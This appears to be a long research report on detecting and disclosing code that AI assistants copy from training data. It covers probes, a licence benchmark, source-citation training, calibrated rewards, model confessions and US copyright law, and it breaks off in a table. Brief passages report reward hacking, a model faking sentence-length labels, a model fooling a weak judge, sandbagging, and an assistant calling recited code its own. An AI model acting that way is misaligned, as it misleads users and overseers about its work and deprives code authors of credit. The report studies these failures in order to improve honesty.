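Product filters miss copied code that is absent from their index or altered too much for their matching rule to catch. The model learned from the copied code, so its internal activity might reveal copying that a filter cannot detect. The model might also be able to answer a direct question about where its code came from.

### Why low surprise is weak evidence

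A model that has memorized a passage can predict each token with near certainty. Researchers measure this as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. For a passage of *n* tokens:

average surprise = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Memorized text has an average close to zero, but so does any text that is easy to predict. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists passages that a model completed without error, one of which is just a run of consecutive dates in July 2014.

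Code contains many predictable tokens. In the library-fines function, the first line has to end with a colon, and after `for loan in` the obvious next word is `loans`. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents 47 rules for when one piece of Python syntax forces or strongly suggests another, such as a closing bracket after an opening one. These rules accounted for 38% of the tokens in a set of 2,000 functions.

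Half of the functions came from The Pile, on which four older open models had trained, and half came from projects created after those models were released. Li and colleagues tested whether average surprise could separate the two groups. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen training function has lower average surprise than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5. Average surprise scored between 0.33 and 0.44, so the new functions were usually easier for the models to predict than the ones they had trained on.

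Length may explain part of this odd result. The new functions averaged 25 lines and the training functions 14, and a model usually predicts later tokens better because more code precedes them.

When Li and colleagues left out the tokens that their rules covered, the score rose to about 0.6. However, the formula in their paper classifies a function as training code if its surprise is above a threshold, the opposite of the usual rule. Unless this is a misprint, much of the improvement may come from reversing the scale, since the plain surprise scores would be 0.56 to 0.67 if reversed. The method also missed at most 19% of the short training functions but 66% to 87% of the long ones, as one would expect if it partly measured length.

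Older tests also found surprise to be a poor guide. *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023) reports that perplexity, which is calculated from average surprise, had an AUROC of 0.58 on CodeGPT, an early code model. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) describes a more elaborate method that reached 0.90 on an older type of network but did poorly on large code models. According to the paper, this is because large models predict both training code and new code with high confidence. If so, a model's confidence becomes weaker evidence of copying as the model gets better at programming.

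### Reading the network's activations

As a network processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations and passes results to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. To build one, a researcher runs the model on examples with known labels, records the activations, and fits a weight to each number in the list so that the weighted sum is high for examples with one label and low for those with the other. Training the probe does not change the model.

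*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) looked for a sign of memorization in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Slonski collected 100 passages the model could recite, including speeches, Bible verses, nursery rhymes and licences, and matched each with a similar passage it could not recite. For example, Slonski paired a famous speech with an obscure one of similar length. Without this matching, a probe could score well just by learning to recognise speeches.

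Slonski labelled 10,000 tokens from these passages by hand, half of them as memorized, and compared the activations of the two groups. A single activation in the eleventh layer separated the groups with 99% accuracy.

That figure is probably too optimistic. Slonski chose the best of many thousands of activations and does not describe checking its accuracy on a separate set of tokens. Tokens from the same passage also tend to behave alike, so the evidence is closer to 200 independent examples than to 10,000.

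Slonski then used another activation from the same layer to label a large collection of web text automatically, and trained full probes on two million of its tokens. These probes reached 99.9% accuracy, but the labels came from the network's own activations, so this mainly shows that a probe can reproduce those labels. The probes' near-100% accuracy on a set of matched passages is better evidence. Slonski left GitHub files out of the web text because code has different patterns from ordinary writing, so the probes' accuracy on code is unknown.

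The signal seems to contribute to recitation. When Slonski subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, the model stopped reciting but still wrote coherent text. In Martin Luther King's line about children who will "one day live in a nation", the model's most likely next word changed from "nation" to "house".

### What a memorization probe would miss

Some of Slonski's other tests suggest how such a probe might fail on code. Slonski read 1,000 sequences that the probe classified as memorized even though the model predicted them badly. About 79% were mostly memorized but had a few unexpected tokens, often because they came from a template in which only details such as a name changed. Another 18% were stock phrases such as "Click here to" and standard disclaimers, which Slonski considers false alarms. A probe for code might also wrongly flag import statements and common error messages.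 It would flag memorized licence headers too, no matter who wrote the code below them.

Nearby text can also distort the probe's score, which runs from 0 for new text to 100 for memorized text. In the tenth layer, the opening of an unfamiliar speech normally scored 0.2, but it scored 52 when five memorized speeches came before it. The probe might similarly mistake a new function for memorized code when an assistant adds it to a file full of well-known code.

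Rewording had the opposite effect. Slonski replaced words in a memorized speech with synonyms and put five other reworded versions above it. The probe's score in the tenth layer fell from 99.8 to 0.2, so it no longer detected the memory. The memory was still helping the model, which predicted the speech better than unfamiliar speeches that Slonski had treated in the same way. Such a probe could miss copied code with new variable names, and would probably miss the functional memorization that Meeus and colleagues found.

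When the prompt already contained five exact copies of a speech, the memorization score in the last layer fell from 98.6 to 41, while the score from a second probe, which Slonski had trained to detect repetition, rose to 100. If the same holds for code, a pair of probes could help show whether an agent recalled code from training or copied it from the user's project.

Even a perfect memorization probe could only indicate that a passage probably has a source. A search tool would still have to find it.

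### Probes tested on code

Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, tested whether probes could detect that a code file had been in a model's training data, but they didn't test for recitation. They averaged a layer's activations over all of a file's tokens and trained a small classifier on the averages. For each kind of text, they used 1,000 files from the model's training data and 1,000 others, keeping a fifth of them for testing.

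On GitHub code, the probe for a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the best score based on the model's output. The probe did best on code in this version of the test, and reached only 0.57 on Wikipedia articles. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report the result for the best layer, which makes the probe look somewhat better than if they had fixed the layer in advance.

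The probe's score rose to 0.91 and then 0.93 when the files from outside the training data shared fewer word sequences with those inside it. The output-based scores also rose, with the best reaching 0.91. The high scores may partly reflect how unusual the outside files were, rather than any trace left by training.

Average surprise scored 0.68 on this GitHub code, far better than in the test by Li and colleagues. One likely reason is that the new code in their test was more recent and much longer than the training code, whereas the GitHub files in *LUMIA* had no such gap in dates. The difference in scores shows how strongly the choice of comparison code affects a membership test.

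Even a good membership score would not settle whether a particular output is copied. For disclosure, a probe would have to detect recitation while the model is writing. Researchers have built probes that predict other properties of generated code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and predict whether the code will work and be secure. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) also deals with security. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for recited code.

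Users of a commercial assistant could not run such a probe because they have no access to the model's activations. The vendor would have to build it into the product.

### Asking 14 models for the licence

Users can still ask the model for the code's licence. LiCoEval, a 2024 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, uses this approach to test whether a model can name the licence of code it has reproduced.

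Xu and colleagues started from 700 million Python files in the World of Code archive and kept those with a licence notice at the top. They then selected functions long and complex enough to meet their standard for striking similarity, beginning with the most widely copied files. They removed any marked as copied from elsewhere or with two licences, which left 4,187. Half came from files found in at least 54 projects. They checked the recorded licence of 352 functions by hand and found no errors.

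Each of 14 models received the function's first line, its description and the code that came before it, and then wrote the body. If the result was strikingly similar to the original, the researchers asked the model for the licence. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct licence for permissive code | Correct licence for copyleft code | LICO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
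| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 | 0.142 |
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 | 0.360 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | No cases | 0.985 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 (0.02%) | 0% of 1 | No cases | 0.714 |
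| GLM-4 9B | 0 | No cases | No cases | 1.000 |

The first three were the best at programming, and they reproduced between 0.88% and 2.01% of the functions. Ordinary use would probably give lower rates, because these functions are among the most copied in open source and the prompts contained much of the original file. But the standard for striking similarity is strict, so the models may have copied more than these figures show.

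The models did much worse on copyleft code. There were only 25 copyleft cases across all 14 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the only two correct answers. No model had more than six cases, so the results for individual models are very uncertain. A model that could name half of all copyleft licences would still get three cases all wrong about one time in eight.

Xu and colleagues combine the results in the LICO score, short for licence compliance:

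LICO = (1 × (1 − *N*) + 2 × *P* + 4 × *C*) ÷ 7

*N* is the share of outputs that are strikingly similar to the original, *P* is the accuracy on permissive code and *C* is the accuracy on copyleft code. Copyleft counts most because Xu and colleagues consider it the greater legal risk. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the calculation is:

(0.98 + 2 × 0.71 + 4 × 0.40) ÷ 7 = 4.00 ÷ 7 = 0.571

The 0.40 stands for two correct answers out of five. With one fewer, the score would have been 0.457.

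If a model has no cases of one kind, the formula gives it full marks for that kind. GLM-4 was asked no questions and therefore has a perfect score. Llama 3 answered its only question wrongly but still ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 58 correctly. Xu and colleagues warn that a high score means little if the model is bad at programming, but the separate accuracy figures are more informative either way.

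### What the licence answers show

A model may be able to answer correctly about permissive code without knowing where the code came from. Apache 2.0 covers 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark. If the reproduced functions had the same mix of licences, a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would be right about 84% of the time on permissive code and never on copyleft code. GPT-4o and the two older GPT models in the test had almost exactly these results, with 81% to 85% on permissive code and 0% on copyleft code. Qwen2's 19 correct answers out of 20 are not clearly better, since always answering "Apache 2.0" would do at least as well about one time in six.

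Xu and colleagues speculate about another reason for the copyleft failures, though they did not test it: vendors may filter their models' answers to avoid admitting the use of copyleft code. The results for open models count against this as a full explanation. Codestral, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and WizardCoder also failed on all six of their copyleft cases, even though their weights are public and people can run them without the vendor's filters.

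The training data may explain more. Copyleft functions make up 27% of the benchmark but only 6% of the strikingly similar outputs, so the models had probably seen fewer copies of them. Some of those copies may have been in permissively licensed projects and lost their original notice, so the model could not have learned the correct licence from them. A licence also normally comes at the top of a file, so training teaches a model to predict the code that follows a licence, but seldom to predict the licence from the code.

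The prompts included any comments at the top of the original file, where the licence notice normally is. Xu and colleagues do not say plainly whether they removed the notice. If they did not, some models may have taken the answer from the prompt.

LiCoEval also does not show whether a model would mention a licence unprompted, because the researchers asked for it. They asked only about code that matched a known original. A model that answers "Apache 2.0" every time would also assign that licence to code it had just composed, and LiCoEval would not count this as an error.

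All 14 models are now long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. Current models may well recognise more code, but researchers who study their recall tend to use outside checks rather than ask the model itself. Muthupandiyan and colleagues, for example, used a separate judge model, which they say was much weaker than the agents it judged.

### Links that do not lead to the source

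An assistant with web search can offer links to similar code, which a user can check more easily than a claim about a licence. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Bing Copilot and Gemini as they were in about 2024. The researchers used CodeSearchNet tasks in six programming languages, choosing only those for which someone had already found a solution on the web. They dropped tasks where the assistant's code was trivial, which left 175 for Bing Copilot and 173 for Gemini.

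Bing Copilot gave links with its code. Gemini often gave none until the researchers asked where they could find more information. When they asked for "the sources" instead, the assistant often replied that the code was "written by me". A model also generates the code it recites from its training data, so this reply does not answer the question, but a user could easily take it to mean that the code is original.

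Two people judged each link, paying particular attention to shared names and literal values. The abstract says that 66% of Bing Copilot's links and 28% of Gemini's were relevant, but these figures do not match the detailed results in the paper, which add up as follows:

| Measure | Bing Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Links about the right task in the right language | 56% | 33% |
| Links to code similar to the assistant's | 21% | 3% |
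| Tasks with at least one link to similar code | 66% | 6% |

The 66% in the abstract therefore seems to be a share of tasks, not of links. The second row is the most useful for a user who wants to credit an author. Only about one in five of Bing Copilot's links, and about one in 35 of Gemini's, led to code resembling what the assistant had written. Some of the others led to pages with no code, including dozens on the website of the picture agency Getty Images.

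The assistants were also bad at choosing among their own links. In an extra test with 30 tasks, the researchers asked the assistants which of their links had the code most similar to their own. Bing Copilot never chose a relevant link, and Gemini chose one four times.

Bifolco and colleagues believe that both assistants found the links with a search tool while or after writing the code. Such a search can find pages about the user's request without finding the source of the code. The researchers recommend searching with the generated code instead, which is how their later tool CodeGenLink works. In their paper on that tool, they write that few of the links in the earlier study were likely to be the "true origin" of the code.

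Occasionally, the code itself contained a better clue. One Python program from Bing Copilot included the address of a page on the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, and one of its links led to an identical program on the same site.

### Can a model read its own signal?

Even if a model's activations differ between recited and new code, its answers may not depend on that difference. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets conditions for counting a model's statement about its own internal state as introspection. The statement must be accurate and depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from reading its own output. The model must also have registered the state internally before putting it into words, although Lindsey had only indirect evidence of this.

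Suppose an assistant writes a function and says it recited the code from Django. The statement may be accurate simply because most such functions come from Django. To meet the second condition, the assistant would have to say something different if it had composed the same function afresh. The third condition matters less to a user than to a scientist, because an assistant that rereads its code and recognises a famous function can name the source just as usefully without introspection.

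Lindsey tested introspection in Claude models by changing their activations. In one experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named such concepts about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected them at a suitable layer and strength. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm", and the models may have invented the other details they gave about the thoughts.

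In another experiment, closer to the question of sources, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey had also added activations for "bread" before that point, the model accepted the word as intended, so its answer depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text. This kind of check would probably not expose recited code, because a model that recites a function predicts each token itself and nothing would seem out of place.

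Other researchers have found simpler explanations for results like these. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies. Hahami and colleagues found that injections can make a model more likely to answer yes to any question about them. Singh and colleagues showed that a model can solve some introspection tasks from clues in the prompt or by detecting that something is abnormal. According to Lederman and Mahowald, models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying what it was. These results weaken the evidence that models can introspect, but do not rule it out.

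Rubin and colleagues compared a model's answers directly with a probe. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one of them, and asked the model which sentence it was. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

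Early in training, a probe could read the information from the model's activations almost perfectly, but the model's own answers were no better than chance. The released model did far better, though its accuracy depended on which layer the researchers changed. When they changed the seventh layer instead of the first, the probe was right 83% of the time and the model 38%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on 288 labelled examples and the model was given none.

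The probe also did better than chance on an untrained network, so finding a signal with a probe is weak evidence that a model has learned to use it. Rubin and colleagues similarly caution that a model able to locate a large, artificial disturbance may have no wider access to its own processing.

Neither Lindsey nor Rubin and colleagues tested code or asked a model where it had learned something. Their interventions also disturbed the model from outside, whereas recitation is part of its normal operation. A direct test would be possible with OLMo 3 32B, because its training data is public and Meeus and colleagues have identified functions that it memorized. Researchers could record its activations while it recites some functions and composes others, train a probe to distinguish recited functions from composed ones, and ask the model which ones it had recited. If the probe succeeded where the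 model failed, a vendor could use the probe instead of the model's account to decide when to search for a source.

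## Training a model to report its sources honestly

A model that names the wrong licence for its code may never have been trained for that task. Some researchers have taught models to cite the training documents behind facts in prose, and others have rewarded models for stating accurately how sure they are. A developer could combine these methods to train a model to report where its code came from.

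### Attaching an identifier to each document

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to cite its training data without a search. They generated 100,000 short documents about fictitious people, each combining facts from two to four biographies. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of each person's surname, such as `bro-goo-aus-joh` for a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. Each fact appeared in only one document.

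The training had two stages:

1. They continued the training of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents with the identifiers inserted.
2. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with the identifier after each answer. Asked where Lora Johnston works, the model had to give the employer and then `bro-goo-aus-joh`.

The test used questions about the other half, whose identifiers the model had seen only in the first stage. Software restricted the model to existing identifiers, so any wrong citation would still point to a real document.

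How well the model cited its sources depended heavily on where the identifier appeared in the document. When it appeared only once, at the beginning or the end, the model learned the facts but cited poorly. Khalifa and colleagues think this is because an identifier at the end teaches the model to predict it from the whole document, whereas a question involves only one fact. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of source was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, the figure was 39.8%, so the model was not just guessing from the surnames.

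Repeating the identifier added about 80% to the length of the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Another method added less text by putting the identifier only once, at the end, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also gave reasonable results, but a code model trained this way would have to recite more of a licensed file before naming its source.

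Both methods needed data augmentation, here copies of each document with the sentences reordered. Repeating the facts in other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. To learn which identifier went with which facts, the model had to train on them together in several arrangements. Documents with more facts were also harder to cite, so source files that contain dozens of functions may be hard to cite too.

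### From invented biographies to real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and new fictional documents. They used titles as identifiers because models recalled titles better than numbers. A language model wrote titles for pages that lacked a good one and merged near-duplicates under a single title.

The simplest method appended the document's title to each stretch of text. A second method, Active Indexing, added synthetic questions and answers. Some named a document and asked about its contents, which trained the model to recall facts from a given source. Others combined passages from several related documents into an answer with citations, which trained it to identify where a fact came from. The synthetic text was seven times as long as the original documents.

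The table shows citation precision, the share of citations that were correct, for a model with 7 billion parameters. On the first two tasks, a citation counted as correct if the cited document supported the claim. On the other two, it had to point to the one document the question came from. GPT-4.1 received three examples of the task but no extra training.

| Documents | Title appended | Title after each fact | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
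|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 20.5% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 11.2% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 2.5% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| New documents | 2.4% | 2.5% | 24.4% | Not reported |

Repeating the identifier had worked on the biographies but helped little with real documents. Active Indexing helped much more, but about two thirds of the citations were still wrong, which would make them a poor basis for telling a programmer whom to credit. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is somewhat unfair because that model had no list of permitted titles and no access to the names that another model had given to web pages.

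Memorizing a document's title did not ensure that the model could cite it later. In tests on the new documents alone, extra passes over the same text raised the share of titles the model could give when shown the full document from 27% to 75%. But when the model had to cite a source for its own answer, the share fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active Indexing reached 95% on the first task and 54% on the second.

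### How code differs from facts in prose

Both of these studies deal with facts in prose. Code is different, which could make citation easier or harder. A recited function repeats its source closely, while an answer to a question usually rephrases it. When Huang and colleagues gave their model a passage taken directly from a document, it named the right title 73% of the time with Active Indexing, compared with 54% for its own answers. That task is closer to naming the source of recited code, but the source of a function rewritten in a different structure would be harder to name.

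Copies are a bigger problem because every fact in the biographies had one source, while code that models often recite may exist in hundreds of projects under different licences. If each copy had its own identifier, the model would learn many competing answers, most of them naming someone who had copied the code. A developer would first have to group the near-copies and find the earliest known version.

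Names may also work less well for code. A file path such as `src/utils.py` describes its contents far less than a scientific paper's title does, so it may be almost as hard to learn as a random number.

### Putting the licence after the code

Xu and colleagues suggest a simpler change for licences, which is to place the licence after the code during training so that the model learns to predict it from the code. They did not test this.

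With the biographies, a single identifier at the end of a document worked poorly by itself, so the order alone would probably not be enough. An assistant usually reproduces one function from a file, and a licence at the end of the file may be too far from that function to help. Repeating the licence after each function would match real use more closely, but it would make the training text longer.

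Training software also tends to pack several documents into one sequence. A licence placed after one file would then come just before the next file, so the model might associate it with the wrong code. Khalifa and colleagues found that this mixing made citation much worse, so they stopped the model from attending to one document while processing another.

Even if the change worked, it would let the model name a licence but not an author. A test would need similar numbers of functions under many different licences, so that the model couldn't do well by guessing the most popular one. It would also need newly composed code, for which the right answer is that no source is known.

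### Labels for a provenance reporter

A developer could instead train the model on its own output. The following procedure is a sketch that combines separately tested parts, and its performance is unknown:

1. Take a model whose training data is available and indexed, such as OLMo 3 32B.
2. Have it write code, both for ordinary requests and from the openings of training files.
3. Search the training data for each output, group the near-copies, and record their licences. Leave out matches that consist of common idioms.
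4. Have the model report on the output and state a probability, for example "likely close to an existing GPL implementation, 70%".
5. Compare the report with the search result and reward the model for an accurate probability.

Mistakes in the search tool or the data set would produce wrong labels. If the search misses a copied function that the model rewrote without changing its behaviour, the label will be "no match", and training will teach the model to deny that kind of copying. If the data set lists the wrong licence for a copied file, the model will learn to repeat the error. The developer would need people to check a sample of the labels, especially for altered copies.

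### Why the reward has to include confidence

Rewarding a model only when it names the correct source encourages it to guess. Suppose the model has written a function and its best guess at the source, Project A, has a 10% chance of being right. Naming Project A sometimes earns a point, while saying it doesn't know never does. The model therefore scores best by always naming a project, and in cases like this one the user gets a wrong citation nine times out of ten.

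Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, correct the same fault in question answering by adding a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the result:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. Applied to Project A, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Report | Average when only correct names earn a point | Brier reward if right | Brier reward if wrong | Average Brier reward |
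|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Project A, 95% sure" | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.90 | −0.71 |
| "Project A, 10% sure" | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| "No known source" | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0 |

The first reward is the same whether the model's claim is confident or cautious, while the second is lower when the model is confident and wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means the model scores best on average by stating the true probability. Damani and colleagues proved that, with their reward, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

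The logarithmic rule is a proper scoring rule, but it lacks this second property. Under it, an honest guess that is right half the time would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by deliberately naming a false source and stating 0% confidence, a useless answer that would score 0.

Even under the Brier reward, the model gets a slightly higher reward for naming Project A with 10% confidence than for naming nothing, so the product would have to hide names below a confidence threshold. A statement about the licence, such as "likely close to an existing GPL implementation", avoids this problem because the model answers a fixed yes-or-no question. The reward is then −(*q* − *a*)². If such code matches GPL code 70% of the time, stating 70% scores −0.21 on average, compared with −0.30 for 100% and −0.25 for 50%.

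In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions from several paragraphs of text, some of which lacked the necessary information. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the Brier reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

### Problems that a scoring rule leaves open

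Because copied code is rare, a model can score almost perfectly without distinguishing copied code from new code. If 1% of outputs match existing code, a model that always states a 1% chance of copying is perfectly calibrated and loses only about 0.01 points per report compared with a perfect reporter. The developer could fix this by training on equal numbers of copied and new functions, but then the model would raise far too many false alarms in normal use. For equally strong evidence in the code, a stated 90% in the balanced training set corresponds to only about 8% when one function in a hundred is copied. Someone would have to convert the probabilities before showing them to users.

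The reward for the report must also not affect how the model writes code. If it did, the model could get a higher reward for reciting a famous function whose source it can name than for writing a new one that has no source, so training it to credit authors could make it copy more.

A search supplies the label, so the developer may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that when the right answer is known, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less random variation. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models this way, using a Brier score that favours the stated confidence closest to the true probability. Training only the report, on code the model has already written, would also remove the incentive to recite.

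Scoring rules may not work as well in practice as in theory. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied a wider family of reward functions, in which the reward for a right answer can vary with confidence, and found "confidence reward hacking" on practical data sets. Reward hacking means that a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. Developers would therefore need to test a provenance reporter on new projects, with labels not used in its training.

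### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a version of GPT-5 Thinking for honesty separately from the quality of its answers. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession. In this report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. A second model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting to cheating raises this score and does not lower the reward for the answer.

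In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length. In the confession, it admitted that the letter did not meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess averaged 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of the unconfessed violations came from unclear instructions or mistakes the model had not detected.

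Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that the method works because telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. A model that has cheated on a programming test can point to the line that cheats, and the judge can check it. To deny the cheating, the model would have to invent a false account, which the judge might not believe. When OpenAI trained the model with a weak judge that could not count words well, the model learned to fool the judge in the letters, but its confessions became more accurate.

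### Would confessions work for copied code?

This argument does not carry over well to code recited from training. A model that fakes a word count can check the count against the text, but a recited function usually contains no evidence that it was copied. Such cases resemble the unnoticed mistakes that accounted for most of the missed confessions. A probe might find a signal of copying inside the model, but training the model to be candid would not be enough if it cannot use that signal when it answers.

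OpenAI's judge needs no external record of what the model did wrong, because it can check the evidence in the confession. To check whether a function resembles a GPL project, however, the judge would need search results. Without them, inventing a plausible source would be no harder for the model than recalling the true one, and the reward could encourage false confessions.

The method looks more promising for coding agents that copy from files they have read. If an agent rewrites a library with the original in its workspace, the session record shows which files it opened. The agent could confess that it read the LGPL version before writing the new one, and the judge could check this against the record. This would not settle whether the new version infringes the licence, but it would disclose the agent's access to the original even if the two versions had a low similarity score.

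Someone would also have to ask the model about copying. Barak and colleagues note that a model might confess honestly to what it is asked about but omit problems that nobody thought to mention. A confession about whether the code meets the user's instructions may not cover copying unless those instructions tell the model to disclose its sources.

### Whether honesty carries over to new tasks

A developer cannot train a reporter on every language and project, so it has to remain honest about code unlike its training examples. The evidence that it would is mixed. In the study by Damani and colleagues, training with the Brier reward reduced average calibration error on six sets of questions outside the training data from 0.40 to 0.21, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 0.46. Even with the Brier reward, stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average, so a programmer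 could not take it at face value.

Confession training also improved reports on tests unlike those used in training, although results varied. Reports got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Most of those failures were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't admit that it had done so to avoid a threshold in the test.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found stronger evidence of transfer. AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

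However, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reports that efforts at Anthropic to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The December 2026 update draws on experience with recent models, but its judgement is general, and it does not test models' reports about their sources. The failures that Chen and colleagues chose, which public benchmarks already measure, may be easier to correct than a broad trait such as character.

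Errors in a model's report of where its code came from are closer to being measurable, provided the training data can be searched. But most of this evidence concerns models that misstate something they could have reported correctly. If that kind of honesty transfers, a model might say "I don't know where this came from" about unfamiliar code, but it still would not know the source.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their work this way, it becomes harder to check their written accounts by reading their reasoning, which is one reason Anthropic wants better ways to inspect activations. A developer could compare a provenance report with a probe of the model's activations as well as with a search.

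### A trained reporter or a search tool

Huang and colleagues compared citation from memory with citation from retrieved documents. They varied the quality of retrieval by mixing results from a basic keyword search with those from a better search based on embeddings. Citation from memory did better when retrieval was poor but worse when it was good. Methods that combined both kinds of citation generally performed best at every level of retrieval quality.

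The case for using search instead of training a model to report its sources is stronger for code than for facts. A retrieved article may support a fact without being where the model learned it, whereas a user can judge a long code match by comparing the two texts. A model trained to report its sources gives only a project's name and a probability, so the user would still have to look up the project to find its copyright notice.

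Search also takes less compute in this setting than the comparison in *Cite Pretrain* suggests. Retrieval there required about 130 times as much input per question because the model had to read the documents it found, whereas a tool that compares finished code with an index does not have to pass any documents through the model. A vendor can also index training data that it does not publish and return only the public projects that match.

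A reporter would be most useful where search works poorly. It might recognise a function whose names or structure have changed, if its training labels include such cases. It could also work offline and reduce the number of searches, although this would matter less if every output could be searched quickly.

An assistant could combine the reporter with a search. The reporter would flag a function and suggest sources, and a slower search would compare the function with those projects and check their licences. The assistant would name an author only if the search confirmed the match. If the search found nothing, the assistant could still tell the user that the code may resemble existing work and give a probability tested on similar cases. A fast search would also have to run on code that the reporter had not flagged, because otherwise any copies the reporter missed would go unchecked.

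## What licences, courts and projects require to be disclosed

US copyright law gives programmers no general right to credit for their code, so the duty to name them usually comes from a licence. When an assistant reproduces code without its notice, a court may have to decide separately whether the output infringes copyright, whether someone broke a licence condition, and whether someone unlawfully removed copyright information. In the best-known lawsuit over a coding assistant, courts have so far decided only the last question.

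### Three legal questions about one function

Suppose an assistant reproduces a forty-line function published under the MIT licence, and a company ships it without the notice the licence requires. The company infringes copyright if the function contains enough original expression, the copied part is substantial, and no defence such as fair use applies. This is true even if the company didn't know the function was copied.

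The MIT licence would have permitted the copying only if the notice was included. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about model-railway software, a US appeals court held that the attribution terms of an open-source licence were conditions of the permission. A user who ignores such a condition may therefore be infringing copyright as well as breaking a contract. If the copying needed no permission, for example because it was fair use, the missing notice would not make it an infringement.

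Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, separately prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright information, and distributing copies while knowing that someone has removed it. Both prohibitions apply only if the defendant knows, or has reason to know, that the act will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. Copyright information includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms for using it, so an MIT notice qualifies.

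| Question | What the claimant must show | Does knowledge matter? | Position in *Doe v. GitHub* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement | Copying of a substantial amount of protected expression | Not for liability | The programmers did not claim it |
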